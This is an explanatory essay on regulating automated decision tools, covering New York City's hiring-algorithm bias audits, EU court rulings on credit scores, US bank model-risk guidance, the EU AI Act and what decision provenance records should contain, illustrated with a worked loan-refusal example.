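In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. Local Law 144 covers "automated employment decision tools", which are software that scores, ranks or screens people for hiring or promotion. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it every year, and must publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

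The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial or ethnic group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, the US warning threshold. But the law sets no minimum ratio, and under the city's guidance employers need not act on the results, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

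The city has no authority over software companies based elsewhere, so it placed the duty on employers, even though most of them rent their tools from suppliers. As a result, the employer's auditor often cannot see the model or its training data. The audit also does not have to describe the employer's own hiring. Auditors may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide the one that uses it badly. Suppose a large employer advances 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women, while a small one advances 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women. The ratio of women's to men's selection rates is 0.5 at the small employer but 0.95 in the pooled data, and both employers may publish the pooled figure. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) adds that the law does not specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole decision process around it.

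For tools that give scores, the auditor must count how many people in each group scored above the sample median, whatever cutoff the employer uses. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. If the employer then interviews only the top 20 and 14 of them are men, the ratio at the real cutoff is 6/14, or 0.43, and the required calculation would not show it. A lender could be falsely reassured in the same way by an audit that ignored its cutoff of 620.

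Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. Some auditors had tested tools on randomly generated applicant scores, which don't show how a tool treats real people. Four large companies that used HireVue's tools appeared to have published results from the same analyses. In 83% of the audits, the employer or supplier did not know the race or sex of some applicants, so the calculations left those people out. Under the extreme assumption that they all belonged to a single group, 70% of the impact ratios could really be below 0.8. Even when the researchers spread them across groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, 28% could be.

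### Employers decide whether the law applies to them

Few employers have published audits or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for audits as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices among 391 employers. We cannot conclude that the other 373 broke the law, because the students could not tell which of them used a tool the law covers.

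New York City's rules cover a hiring tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law therefore covers an employer that gives a tool's score 51% of the weight, but not one that uses the same software and weighs its score equally with an interview. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies, without needing anyone's approval, and job seekers have no formal way to challenge the decision. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city but still used them elsewhere.

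Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for a missing audit that an outsider cannot interpret. The employer might have no such tool, might have decided that its tool is exempt, or might be breaking the law. A regulator therefore cannot calculate what share of employers comply, and researchers cannot tell whether the published audits resemble the unpublished ones.

The published audits probably don't represent the tools on the market. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, yet people who work for audit firms told researchers in a companion study that many tools, perhaps most, fall short of that level. Some said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A lawyer might well advise this, because a year of maximum fines for one violation comes to $547,500, and a discrimination case in which the audit served as evidence could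 cost far more. In the later and larger collection by Gerchick and colleagues, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two figures are less contradictory than they seem, since one audit can contain dozens of ratios and needs only one below 0.8 to be counted.

### The state checks the city

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the State Comptroller published *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, an audit that judged the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential instances, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence,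 the data and methods, and whether the companies had posted the required information. They are only potential instances because state auditors do not rule on whether a company broke city law.

The comparison works much like Gujarat's re-measurements, but tests the regulator. It understates the problem because the department had taken its 32 companies from lists of published bias audits compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group. Every company reviewed had therefore published something, so the review could not have caught an employer that ignored the law completely.

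The department relied mainly on complaints to find such employers, and it received very few. State auditors tested this system by calling 311, the city's line for public services. Three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department, and one operator told the caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Even a working line would have produced few complaints, because applicants seldom know that software helped reject them, let alone how much it influenced the decision.

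Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Their employer, DCI Consulting Group, sells these bias audits. The department agreed to improve its handling of complaints, track when annual audits fall due and consult the city's technology office. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the potential violations the state had found. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That defence is weak because the department had no reliable way of collecting such evidence.

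### How to choose, pay and protect auditors

Accreditation is the most popular remedy. Costanza-Chock and colleagues recommended a formal system for evaluating auditors in 2022, and Gerchick and colleagues raised licensing again in 2025. Accreditation would help a small lender identify a competent firm if the profession agreed on what competence involves. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by practising auditors, sets out fixed criteria for a Local Law 144 audit, and an accrediting body would need something similar for each kind of predictor. But Gujarat's auditors were also certified, so accreditation would do little for honesty unless the accrediting body re-checked samples of auditors' work and expelled those who failed. It should also apply only to audits that a law requires, or it could shut out the academics and journalists who have found many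 of the worst faults.

An auditor whom the client can replace has a reason to be lenient, and a client that dislikes one firm's answer can try another, a practice known as opinion shopping. A regulator could address the cause of both problems by assigning auditors and paying them from a levy on suppliers. The objection is cost, since Gujarat's flat fee was nearly double what plants had been paying, before counting the re-checks. But some of that increase paid for measurements that auditors should have been taking all along, and auditing each model once at the supplier would spread the cost over many deployers. A shortage of auditors may be the greater obstacle. Gerchick and colleagues found that only 11 firms had conducted all the New York audits, and random assignment achieves little when there are few firms to choose from or most of them already work for the supplier.

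Another option is to pay people for finding faults. In 2021 Twitter published the code it used to crop images and offered cash prizes to anyone who could show that the code was biased or harmful. Participants earn nothing for a clean result, which reverses the usual incentive. This approach suits a tool whose output anyone can inspect, but it would work less well for a credit score, because outsiders would need confidential records of who repaid.

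Auditors may also need legal protection. In their survey of other fields, Raji and colleagues list access rights, immunity from lawsuits and protection from retaliation among the issues an audit system has to settle. Protecting the audited company is more contentious. An employer that publishes a poor result in New York gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it, and this risk may have grown in December 2025, when the state wrote into its human rights law that a practice can be discriminatory without any intent to discriminate. A safe harbour, meaning a promise that nobody may use the audit against the company, would make publication less frightening, but it could also let a company keep using a tool it knows is biased. A narrower version would protect a company that publishes a bad result and corrects the fault by a deadline.

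Connecticut chose a milder incentive in 2026. Its law requires employers to tell candidates about automated hiring tools from October 2027 but does not require bias audits, as Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains. Courts hearing a discrimination claim may consider the employer's own bias testing. Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026) reports that Colorado's replacement for its earlier AI law also relies on notices, explanations and human review on request, though a federal court has put its enforcement on hold. These duties are cheaper than audits and may help a person who suspects a mistake, but they will not reveal a fault that shows up only when someone compares thousands of cases.

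Some critics doubt that more audits would help, because of the risk of audit washing. One supplier in New York claimed that its audit had ensured its screening was free of any bias, but the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" despite lacking demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues could not find a published audit in which that firm had failed anyone. The face recognition company Clearview AI advertised perfect accuracy under a civil rights group's test method, but that result had no bearing on the lawsuits over how the company had collected people's photographs.

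This is a stronger argument against audits that nobody re-checks than against auditing itself, since false reports in Gujarat fell by four-fifths once the incentives changed. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the regulator before using a tool, and that the regulator keep all audits in one public place. Weak audits would then be easier to spot, but employers that consider themselves exempt would still not register any. The city could therefore require every large employer to declare whether it uses such software and how much weight it gives the output. A false declaration would itself be a violation, and inspectors could check a random sample of the employers that said they don't use such software.

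## Who answers for a predictor bought from someone else?

When an auditor finds a fault in a credit score that a lender bought, the supplier and the lender can each deny responsibility. Suppose the lender refuses an applicant who scored 604 because its cutoff is 620. The supplier can say that it only provided the score and that the lender chose the cutoff. The lender can say that it did not build the model and doesn't know the weights that turned the applicant's payment history into a 604. Both excuses are partly true, but an applicant who accepts both has nobody to ask about the refusal.

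EU data protection law closes much of this gap by treating some scores as decisions in themselves. US bank regulators advise large banks to check the models they buy, but there is no penalty for ignoring the advice. The EU's AI Act places duties on suppliers, lenders and the firms that sell components to suppliers, though most of those duties will not apply to credit scores before December 2027.

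### A score can itself be a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, considered a case in which SCHUFA, a German company that scores consumers for banks and other businesses, told a woman that its customers made the actual decisions. According to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused the woman, whom the court calls OQ, a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and told it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score, which was 85.96% according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), and described its method in broad terms. It refused to disclose the factors or their weights, which it called trade secrets.

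OQ complained to the regional data protection authority, lost, and went to court in Wiesbaden. Her case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they affect a person legally or in a similarly significant way. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract with that person, authorised by EU or national law that provides safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. If SCHUFA had made no decision, Article 22 did not apply to it, and it did not owe OQ the fuller explanation required for an automated decision.

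The CJEU held that producing a score is a decision when the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it in making, carrying out or ending a contract. The judges tested the score against each condition in Article 22. The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble includes "measures" in the term, with the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The judges therefore read the word broadly enough to cover a calculated probability. The scoring was plainly automatic. As for its effect, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused almost everyone whose score was too low.

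The judges also considered what would happen if only the lender's refusal counted as an automated decision. OQ could not have demanded the logic of the score from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have made no automated decision. She could have demanded it from the lender, but the lender generally wouldn't have it. Two companies could then avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

A supplier in SCHUFA's position therefore needs one of the three exceptions before it may produce the score. If it relies on a national law, that law must require it to use appropriate statistical methods, keep the risk of error low, correct inaccurate data and guard against discrimination. The law must also let people put their case to a human being and challenge the result. These safeguards cover the quality of the score as well as its explanation, so the supplier has a legal reason to test its model. The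 Wiesbaden court doubted that Germany's statute on scoring qualified, because it regulates the use of scores and not their creation. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

### How heavily must the lender rely on it?

Much now depends on the words "draws strongly". In *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, Boardman and Lölfing, lawyers at Bird & Bird, say they think commentators have read the judgment too broadly. In their experience, credit agencies typically tell lenders by contract not to base a decision on the score alone. They conclude that the CJEU's premise was questionable and that a score that is only one factor among several remains outside Article 22.

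They are right about the limit, but a contract clause is poor evidence of what a lender does. Our lender refuses everyone below 620, regardless of its contract. Having a loan officer sign off on each refusal would change little if the officer overturned only one in a hundred, because the score would still determine almost every outcome. The clause does show that a supplier may honestly not know how its customers use the score.

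In his Verfassungsblog article, Nathan Genicot describes the same difficulty from the applicant's side. The same score could count as a decision at a bank that applies a cutoff but not at one that weighs it with other evidence. The supplier has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not yet know who will use the score. Landlords, employers and insurers use credit scores too. Genicot suggests treating every credit agency's score as a decision, and points out that the US Fair Credit Reporting Act already makes agencies disclose scores and the key factors behind them, however the scores are later used.

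Such a rule would be easier to apply, but it would also put scores that hardly matter to anyone under a general prohibition. Without the rule, a supplier could still reduce the uncertainty by asking each customer whether it refuses people below a fixed score. The supplier already has a contract with each customer, and a lender that lied would have trouble blaming the supplier afterwards.

### An explanation the applicant can use

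The CJEU returned to credit scoring in February 2025 to decide how much a supplier must explain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good, which made the refusal puzzling. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not told her enough about the logic of the assessment, and the court that had to enforce this finding asked the CJEU how much the firm had to tell her.

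datenschutz-notizen, a German data protection blog, quotes the central passage: the supplier must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. Handing over the algorithm does not satisfy this duty, according to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release, because most people could not understand it. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might.

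Suppose a credit bureau has wrongly recorded that our applicant missed a payment. If the supplier tells her that her score would be 631 instead of 604 without this entry, she knows what to dispute and that winning the dispute would take her past the cutoff. This disclosure reveals almost nothing about the supplier's formula.

Suppliers can still claim trade secrecy, but MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that they must give the disputed information to an authority or court, which decides the claim by weighing the two sides' interests. Austria had a rule that generally denied access when disclosure would endanger a trade secret, and the judgment made that rule unlawful.

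An explanation, like the notices that Connecticut and Colorado chose, works best against errors about one person. It will not show people with short credit histories that a formula undervalues all of them, and neither judgment gives them the data to find out.

Article 22 had not been amended as of early December 2026. The European Commission has proposed rewriting it, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the new version would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, dropped that change. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) reports that the Council agreed its negotiating position on the wider reform on 21 October, but that the European Parliament had not adopted one. Until the two agree,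 Article 22 keeps the wording on which the SCHUFA judgment is based.

### US guidance for banks that buy models

On 17 April 2026, the US Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued joint guidance on managing models. The guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2, replaced guidance from 2011 known as SR 11-7. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) records that the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models at the same time.

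The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* centres on "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. These experts need the skill to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing for the bank to act on their reports. A statistician who reports to the head of lending might have the skill but lack the independence and standing.

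These experts check whether a model's design and assumptions make sense, compare its predictions with what happened, and repeat the comparison as customers and markets change. The regulators recognise that a supplier may withhold code, data or methods, but say the same principles still apply. The bank should learn what it can about the model's design, data and performance, then test the model on the bank's own results. It should also document and justify any customisation.

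Our lender could do much of this without seeing the supplier's code. If the supplier says that 5 in 100 people who score 620 will default within two years, the lender should expect about 100 defaults among 2,000 such borrowers. If 150 default, it has grounds to question the supplier, and it can raise its cutoff or adjust the score in the meantime. The lender may not know why the score is wrong, but it can't claim that it had no way to discover the error.

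However, the regulators state that ignoring the guidance will not lead to supervisory criticism, although they can still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of models. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and to smaller banks only if they depend heavily on complex models or go beyond ordinary community banking. The guidance does not apply to lenders that aren't banks.

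The 2011 guidance was also non-binding, but it was far more demanding. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell compares the two versions in *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Under the old version, a bank was supposed to review each model at least once a year, obtain evidence from suppliers about how they had developed their models, and plan for losing a supplier. The new version sets no timetable for reviews, calls for banks to develop an "understanding" of a bought model, and does not mention contingency plans.

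There is a reasonable case for the change, since a bank with 500 models gains little from reviewing its least important one every year, and rigid rules can encourage staff to produce paperwork that nobody reads. But the more discretion a bank has over what to test, the less likely it is to test for harm to people it never lent to. The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, and directs banks to concentrate on the models that matter most to their business. A score that wrongly turns away good borrowers loses the bank some interest, which may look minor beside the losses from a model that misprices its bonds.

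The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which carries out tasks in several steps with little supervision, because the regulators consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". A lender that buys a conventional score therefore has federal advice on how to validate it, but one that uses a language model to read bank statements and recommend refusals must work out its own controls. Banks' general duty to manage risk still applies to these systems. In April the regulators said they would soon ask for information on how banks use them.

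### How the AI Act divides the work

The AI Act sets rules according to what an AI system is for. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes systems that judge people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those used to detect financial fraud. A system's "provider" is whoever develops it and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, so the supplier of a score will usually be a provider.

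Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text of the law, sets out the duties of providers and deployers. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, achieve suitable accuracy, make automatic logging possible, and give deployers usable instructions. Before selling the system, the provider must also assess whether it complies with the Act. For credit scoring, the provider makes this assessment itself, without an outside auditor, so the Act does nothing about a supplier's incentive to judge its own product leniently.

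The deployer must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor how the system performs and tell people that it is using the system on them. If it controls the input data, it must also check that they are relevant. Before lenders first use a credit-scoring system, they must assess its effect on people's fundamental rights, which most private companies don't have to do. Anyone seriously affected by the resulting decision can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already provides that right.

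The Act also covers firms further up the supply chain. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes real supply chains as often far more complex than the Act's fixed roles. A scoring company might use one firm's model to sort bank transactions and another's to read payslips. Under Article 25, each component supplier must agree in writing with the provider on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. The European Union tightened this article in July 2026 by naming AI models explicitly and making breaches punishable by fines. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model such as a large language model.

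A lender can become a provider without meaning to. The European Commission's *Article 25* explains that this happens when a deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A lender that uses a general chatbot to decide who deserves a loan has probably done the last of these. The chatbot's original provider must then hand over documentation, disclose known failures and allow access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of service might therefore leave the lender with all the duties of a provider but without most of the documents it needs to perform them.

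### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amending regulation, signed on 8 July 2026, delays the rules until 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

Even then, many credit scores will be exempt. The rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. Under the preamble to the amendment, the supplier may keep selling units of the same type and model as long as the design stays the same. A supplier that launches a score in November 2027 could therefore offer it to new lenders for years without meeting the new requirements. Suppliers periodically refit their formulas to fresh data, and they will have a strong incentive to argue that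 changing the weights does not significantly change the design. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030.

One change helps auditors sooner, by making it easier to test a score for ethnic bias. Such tests usually require data on ethnicity, which the GDPR generally forbids companies to process. The amended AI Act lets both providers and deployers use this data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, provided that other data would not suffice and that they delete it afterwards. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) justifies including deployers on the grounds that their own actions can cause bias. The Act does not require lenders to run this test.

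### What the lender and its supplier would owe

The table shows what each regime would mean for our lender and the company that sells it the score, assuming the lender refuses everyone who scores below 620.

| Regime | Who must test | Who must explain | Who faces a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR after SCHUFA | The supplier, as part of the safeguards for an automated decision; the lender for its own automated decisions | The supplier for the score, the lender for its own automated decision | Either, for its own breach |
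| US guidance, SR 26-2 | Nobody strictly; large banks should validate the score | Not covered; US credit law makes the lender give reasons | Nobody for ignoring the guidance alone; the bank for unlawful or unsafe conduct |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | The supplier before sale; the lender monitors the score in use | The lender | The supplier, the lender, and a component supplier that breaks its duty to cooperate |

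A company that breaches people's rights under the GDPR, including those in Article 22, can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most breaches of the AI Act's high-risk rules, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of that turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the AI Act's maximum is the lower of the two amounts, so a small lender with a turnover of €20 million would face a fine of at most €600,000 for such a breach.

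If a wrongly recorded payment caused the applicant's score of 604, she is in a fairly good position in both the EU and the US. In the EU she can make the supplier explain the score and correct the record. In the US the lender must give her its main reasons, and she can dispute the entry with the credit bureau.

Suppose instead that her score is accurate and the cutoff is wrong. The lender charges 25% interest, so it would profit from lending to people who score 580, but it copied its cutoff of 620 from a loan with a lower interest rate. The supplier has done nothing wrong. The GDPR lets the applicant contest the decision, but there is no inaccurate data to correct. The US guidance excludes simple rules with no statistical theory behind them, and a copied cutoff is arguably such a rule. The AI Act requires the lender to consider the risks to applicants but doesn't specify how it should justify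 the number. None of the three clearly requires anyone to show that 620 is the right cutoff, even though it decides the outcome for everyone who scores between 580 and 620.

The AI Act also applies more clearly when a lender runs a supplier's software on its own computers, which makes the lender a deployer, than when the supplier runs the model and sends over a score. In the second case, the lender could argue that it doesn't use an AI system, only a figure that somebody else's system produced. The lender would then be the one using the old gap to avoid responsibility. The CJEU has not ruled on this point, but its reasoning in SCHUFA suggests that it would resist an argument that strips applicants of protection because of how two companies organise their business.

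### Should the supplier, the lender or both be liable?

The main argument for making the supplier liable is that it serves many lenders, so it would have more reason than any one of them to look for faults. Suppose a fault in the formula will cost wrongly refused applicants $20,000 at each of 50 lenders, $1 million in total, and finding it would cost $100,000. A lender that must compensate only its own applicants will not spend $100,000 to avoid paying $20,000, but a supplier that must compensate all of them would spend it to avoid paying $1 million. The lenders could share the cost of finding the fault, but they are competitors, and each would prefer the others to pay. The supplier also has the code and the development data, so it can investigate a suspected fault that a lender could only report.

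SCHUFA's defence has some merit as an objection to this. The supplier does not choose the cutoff, the loan or the interest rate, just as Epic did not choose each hospital's alert threshold. A supplier that had to pay for every customer's mistakes might charge more, or stop scoring people with sparse records, whose scores are most likely to be wrong.

Supporters of lender liability can argue that the lender chose the supplier, profits from the loans and is the only company the applicant has dealt with. She can complain without first finding out who built the model. If lenders had to pay for the effects of bad scores, they would demand test results and warranties from suppliers, and suppliers with poor models would lose business. But lenders can make these demands only if they have some power over the supplier. A small lender that needs a score from one of a handful of national credit bureaus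 will probably have to sign whatever contract the bureau offers.

It is better to hold both the supplier and the lender liable, provided that each pays for what it controls. The supplier should answer for the records, the formula and any accuracy claims it makes. The lender should answer for the cutoff, for running the software correctly, and for using the score on people it was not built for. Each should also have a duty to pass on information the other needs, such as a change in the formula or an unexpected rise in defaults.

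The usual objection to shared responsibility is that it lets each party assume the other has done the checking, as happened with the Dutch reoffending score OxRec. The law can counter this by letting the applicant recover the whole loss from either company, and the two companies can then divide the cost between them. The GDPR already does so where several companies are involved in the same processing and each is responsible for the damage. Because either company might have to pay for the other's errors, the lender has a reason to ask for evidence before it buys, and the supplier has a reason to ask about the lender's cutoffs.

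Compensation alone will not be enough, because few applicants will sue. An applicant would have to suspect the score, show that it was wrong, and show that she would otherwise have got the loan, for a loss that may be a few hundred euros in extra interest at another lender. Regulators' fines matter more when many people each lose a small amount. Regulators setting a fine and companies dividing a cost between them will both need to know which version of the score the lender received, what data went into it and what the lender's software did with it.

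## What must a provenance record contain?

A regulator can't fine anyone for a bad refusal, and two companies can't divide the compensation, until somebody has reconstructed how the refusal came about. A provenance record makes this possible by showing where an input came from, which version of a model produced it, what each organisation did to it and who handled it. Singh and colleagues call for records that cover the whole chain behind an automated decision, which they name "decision provenance".

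An automated decision depends on earlier records and can also affect later ones. Our applicant's refusal depended on her payment record and her score. The credit bureau may also log the lender's inquiry, and the number of recent inquiries can lower her next score. If the bureau had wrongly recorded a missed payment, a lender that traced only the inputs could correct its own refusal, but nobody would know which other decisions the error had affected.

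No single organisation holds all of this. The bureau has the payments, the supplier has the formula and the lender has the cutoff. Singh and colleagues expect each organisation to keep its own part, because the records are bulky and often sensitive. The parts then have to be linked. A request number stored by both the supplier and the lender would solve much of that problem, and the supplier could provide one without revealing its formula.

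A lender can also use provenance before it makes a lending decision. Singh and colleagues suggest that software could screen out data past an expiry date, or stop a model from running on data whose source is recognisably different from that of its training data. A lender could use the second rule to send people with no borrowing history to a loan officer instead of scoring them.

### What to record, from purchase to complaint

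Much of what an auditor needs dates from long before the refusal. In an approach called reviewability, Cobbe, Lee and Singh divide an automated decision process into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation, and ask what an organisation should record at each stage. According to the summary in Brandes's *Record Sufficiency* (2026), they judge the information by whether it is relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible in its context.

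When commissioning a score, our lender would record why it wanted the score, what the score should predict and what accuracy the supplier promised. The American health systems that used predicted cost to find patients in need might have noticed the mismatch if they had written their purpose next to the model's target. During model building, the supplier would record its training data and tests. Decision records cover each case and what staff did, including the search terms they used, which the Barcelona employment agency failed to keep. Investigation records cover complaints, audits and repairs, so that the next auditor doesn't have to rediscover an old fault.

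Cobbe, Lee and Singh leave the format of these records to later work.

### The record of one refusal

W3C PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard for recording provenance, describes it in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing, such as a credit report or a score. An activity uses entities and produces new ones. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software with some responsibility for what happened. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (Moghaddam, 2026) applies the standard to decisions that staff prepare with AI, so that an auditor can trace a decision back to the evidence, the model version and the person who approved it.

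In our example, the credit report is an entity. The supplier (an agent) runs its scoring model (an activity) on the report and produces a score of 604, which is another entity. The lender then compares 604 with its cutoff of 620 and issues the refusal. An auditor can follow these links back from the refusal to the missed payment. But PROV is a general standard, so someone still has to choose which details a lender should keep.

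Suppose the applicant asked for $8,000 at 25% interest. The bureau had wrongly recorded a missed payment, and without it she would have scored 631. The lender's record might look like this (the details are invented):

| Field | Entry | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Refused on 12 March 2026, for this application only; $8,000 at 25% interest | Whether the lender notified her in time, and which loan the cutoff had to suit |
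| Source data and date | Copy of her credit report, with payments up to 28 February; one missed payment in November 2025 | Whether the data were right and recent |
| Supplier | Its name and its number for this score request | Who can explain the score |
| Model version | 4.2, in use since January 2026 | Which formula to test, and whom else it scored |
| Score and main factors | 604; recent missed payment, short credit history | Whether the formula gives 604 on these data, and whether the refusal letter gave the right reasons |
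| Cutoff | Refuse below 620 | Whether the lender applied the same rule to everyone |
| Who set the cutoff, and why | Head of consumer lending, June 2024; copied from a loan at 10% interest | Whether 620 suits this loan |
| Lender's software | Release 31 | Whether the software follows the rule on paper |
| Override | None; a loan officer reviewed the case after seeing the score | Whether a person had any real influence |
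| Route of challenge | The credit bureau for the missed payment; the lender's review desk for the decision | Whether she had a way to get the mistake corrected |
| Onward effects | Inquiry reported to the credit bureau | Which later decisions a correction may need to reach |

A lender that uses a language model to read bank statements would need more fields. Moghaddam's design requires every AI-generated item to be linked to the model version, the prompt version, the retrieved documents and any human edits. Without the model and prompt versions, the lender could not tell whether a recommendation changed because of the applicant's circumstances or because of a software update.

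### What a missing field makes impossible

Suppose the supplier discovers that version 4.2 deducted up to 30 points too many from people with a recent missed payment. The lender refused 10,000 people that year, 2,000 of them using version 4.2. Anyone below 590 would still have failed with 30 more points, so the lender only needs to reopen the cases of people who scored from 590 to 619 on that version, perhaps 300 in all. Without the version number, it would also have to reopen cases in that range that other versions had scored correctly. If it had not kept the scores either, it would have to reopen all 10,000 cases or ignore the fault.

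The lender needs to keep a copy of the credit report, or at least of the data used to calculate the score, because the bureau's file will change. If the applicant has the missed payment removed in April, an auditor who looks at the bureau's file in May will see a clean history next to a score of 604, and the formula will look faulty even though the fault was in the data. The lender also needs to record the score's date. An auditor who didn't know that a score dated from the pause in US student loan reporting might blame the model for ignoring missed payments that were not yet in the bureaus' files.

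An auditor may find that the lender approved one applicant with a score of 612 and refused another with the same score. If the lender did not record the cutoff, the auditor can't tell whether it changed between the two decisions or the lender treated the two people differently. The record should also give the reason for the cutoff. In our example, the entry shows that the lender copied 620 from a loan at a much lower interest rate. The law may not clearly require the lender to justify the number, but the entry makes it obvious that nobody had tested it on this loan.

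The override field is easy to fill in badly. Inspectors who reviewed the Dutch reoffending score OxRec could not tell whether officers who agreed with the score would have reached the same conclusion without it. A lender could avoid this problem by having loan officers record their own view before they see the score, at least in a sample of cases. Those entries would help a court decide whether the lender "draws strongly" on the score, which is the test in the SCHUFA judgment.

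If the record omits the route of challenge, an applicant might spend weeks arguing with the lender about an entry that only the bureau can correct.

Software can capture some of these fields automatically. Singh and colleagues distinguish "observed" provenance, which a platform collects by watching data move between programs, from "disclosed" provenance, which an application records because its developers programmed it to. Observed provenance misses less but produces enormous volumes of data, while disclosed provenance contains only what the developers thought to include. Neither kind will include the reason the head of lending chose 620 unless that person writes it down.

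The lender should create the record when it makes the decision. Brandes takes this requirement from administrative law. American courts judge a government agency's action by the reasons the agency relied on at the time, and under a 2020 Supreme Court ruling the agency may later elaborate on those reasons but may not add new ones. A lender is not a government agency, but it too will be tempted to choose the reasons that look best if it writes them down only after a complaint. The lender also has to keep the record long enough, since nobody can check a claim about defaults within two years if the lender deletes the record after one.

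### Ten questions for a decision record

The fields above came from thinking about one kind of loan, but Brandes, an independent researcher, tries to work out what the record of any single decision must contain. In Brandes's account, a record is sufficient if it is true and someone with only the record and the items it cites can explain the decision, see the limits of what it establishes, work through it again, and challenge it.

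Brandes derives ten questions from these four uses and defends each with a removal test. A question belongs on the list if leaving only its answer out of the record would prevent at least one of the four uses. The table applies the questions to our refusal and gives Brandes's grades for how fully a public record format under the EU's Digital Services Act answers them.

| Question | Answer for the loan refusal | Digital Services Act format |
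|---|---|---|
| What did someone assert or ask for, and who was it? | The applicant asked for $8,000 | In part |
| Why was the answer not already obvious? | Her score was close to a cutoff that nobody had tested on this loan | No |
| What material did the decision rest on? | The credit report and the score | In full |
| Who or what decided? | The lender's software, with no override | In full |
| Which rule applied, and how? | Refuse below 620; she scored 604 | In full |
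| What was the result, and how far and how long does it apply? | Refusal of this application only | In full |
| What does the result not establish? | That she would fail to repay | In part |
| What has to stay true for the result to hold? | That she really missed a payment | No |
| Can someone repeat the decision, and which parts not? | Anyone can apply the cutoff; only the supplier can recompute the score | No |
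| Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it? | The bureau for the data, the lender for the decision | No |

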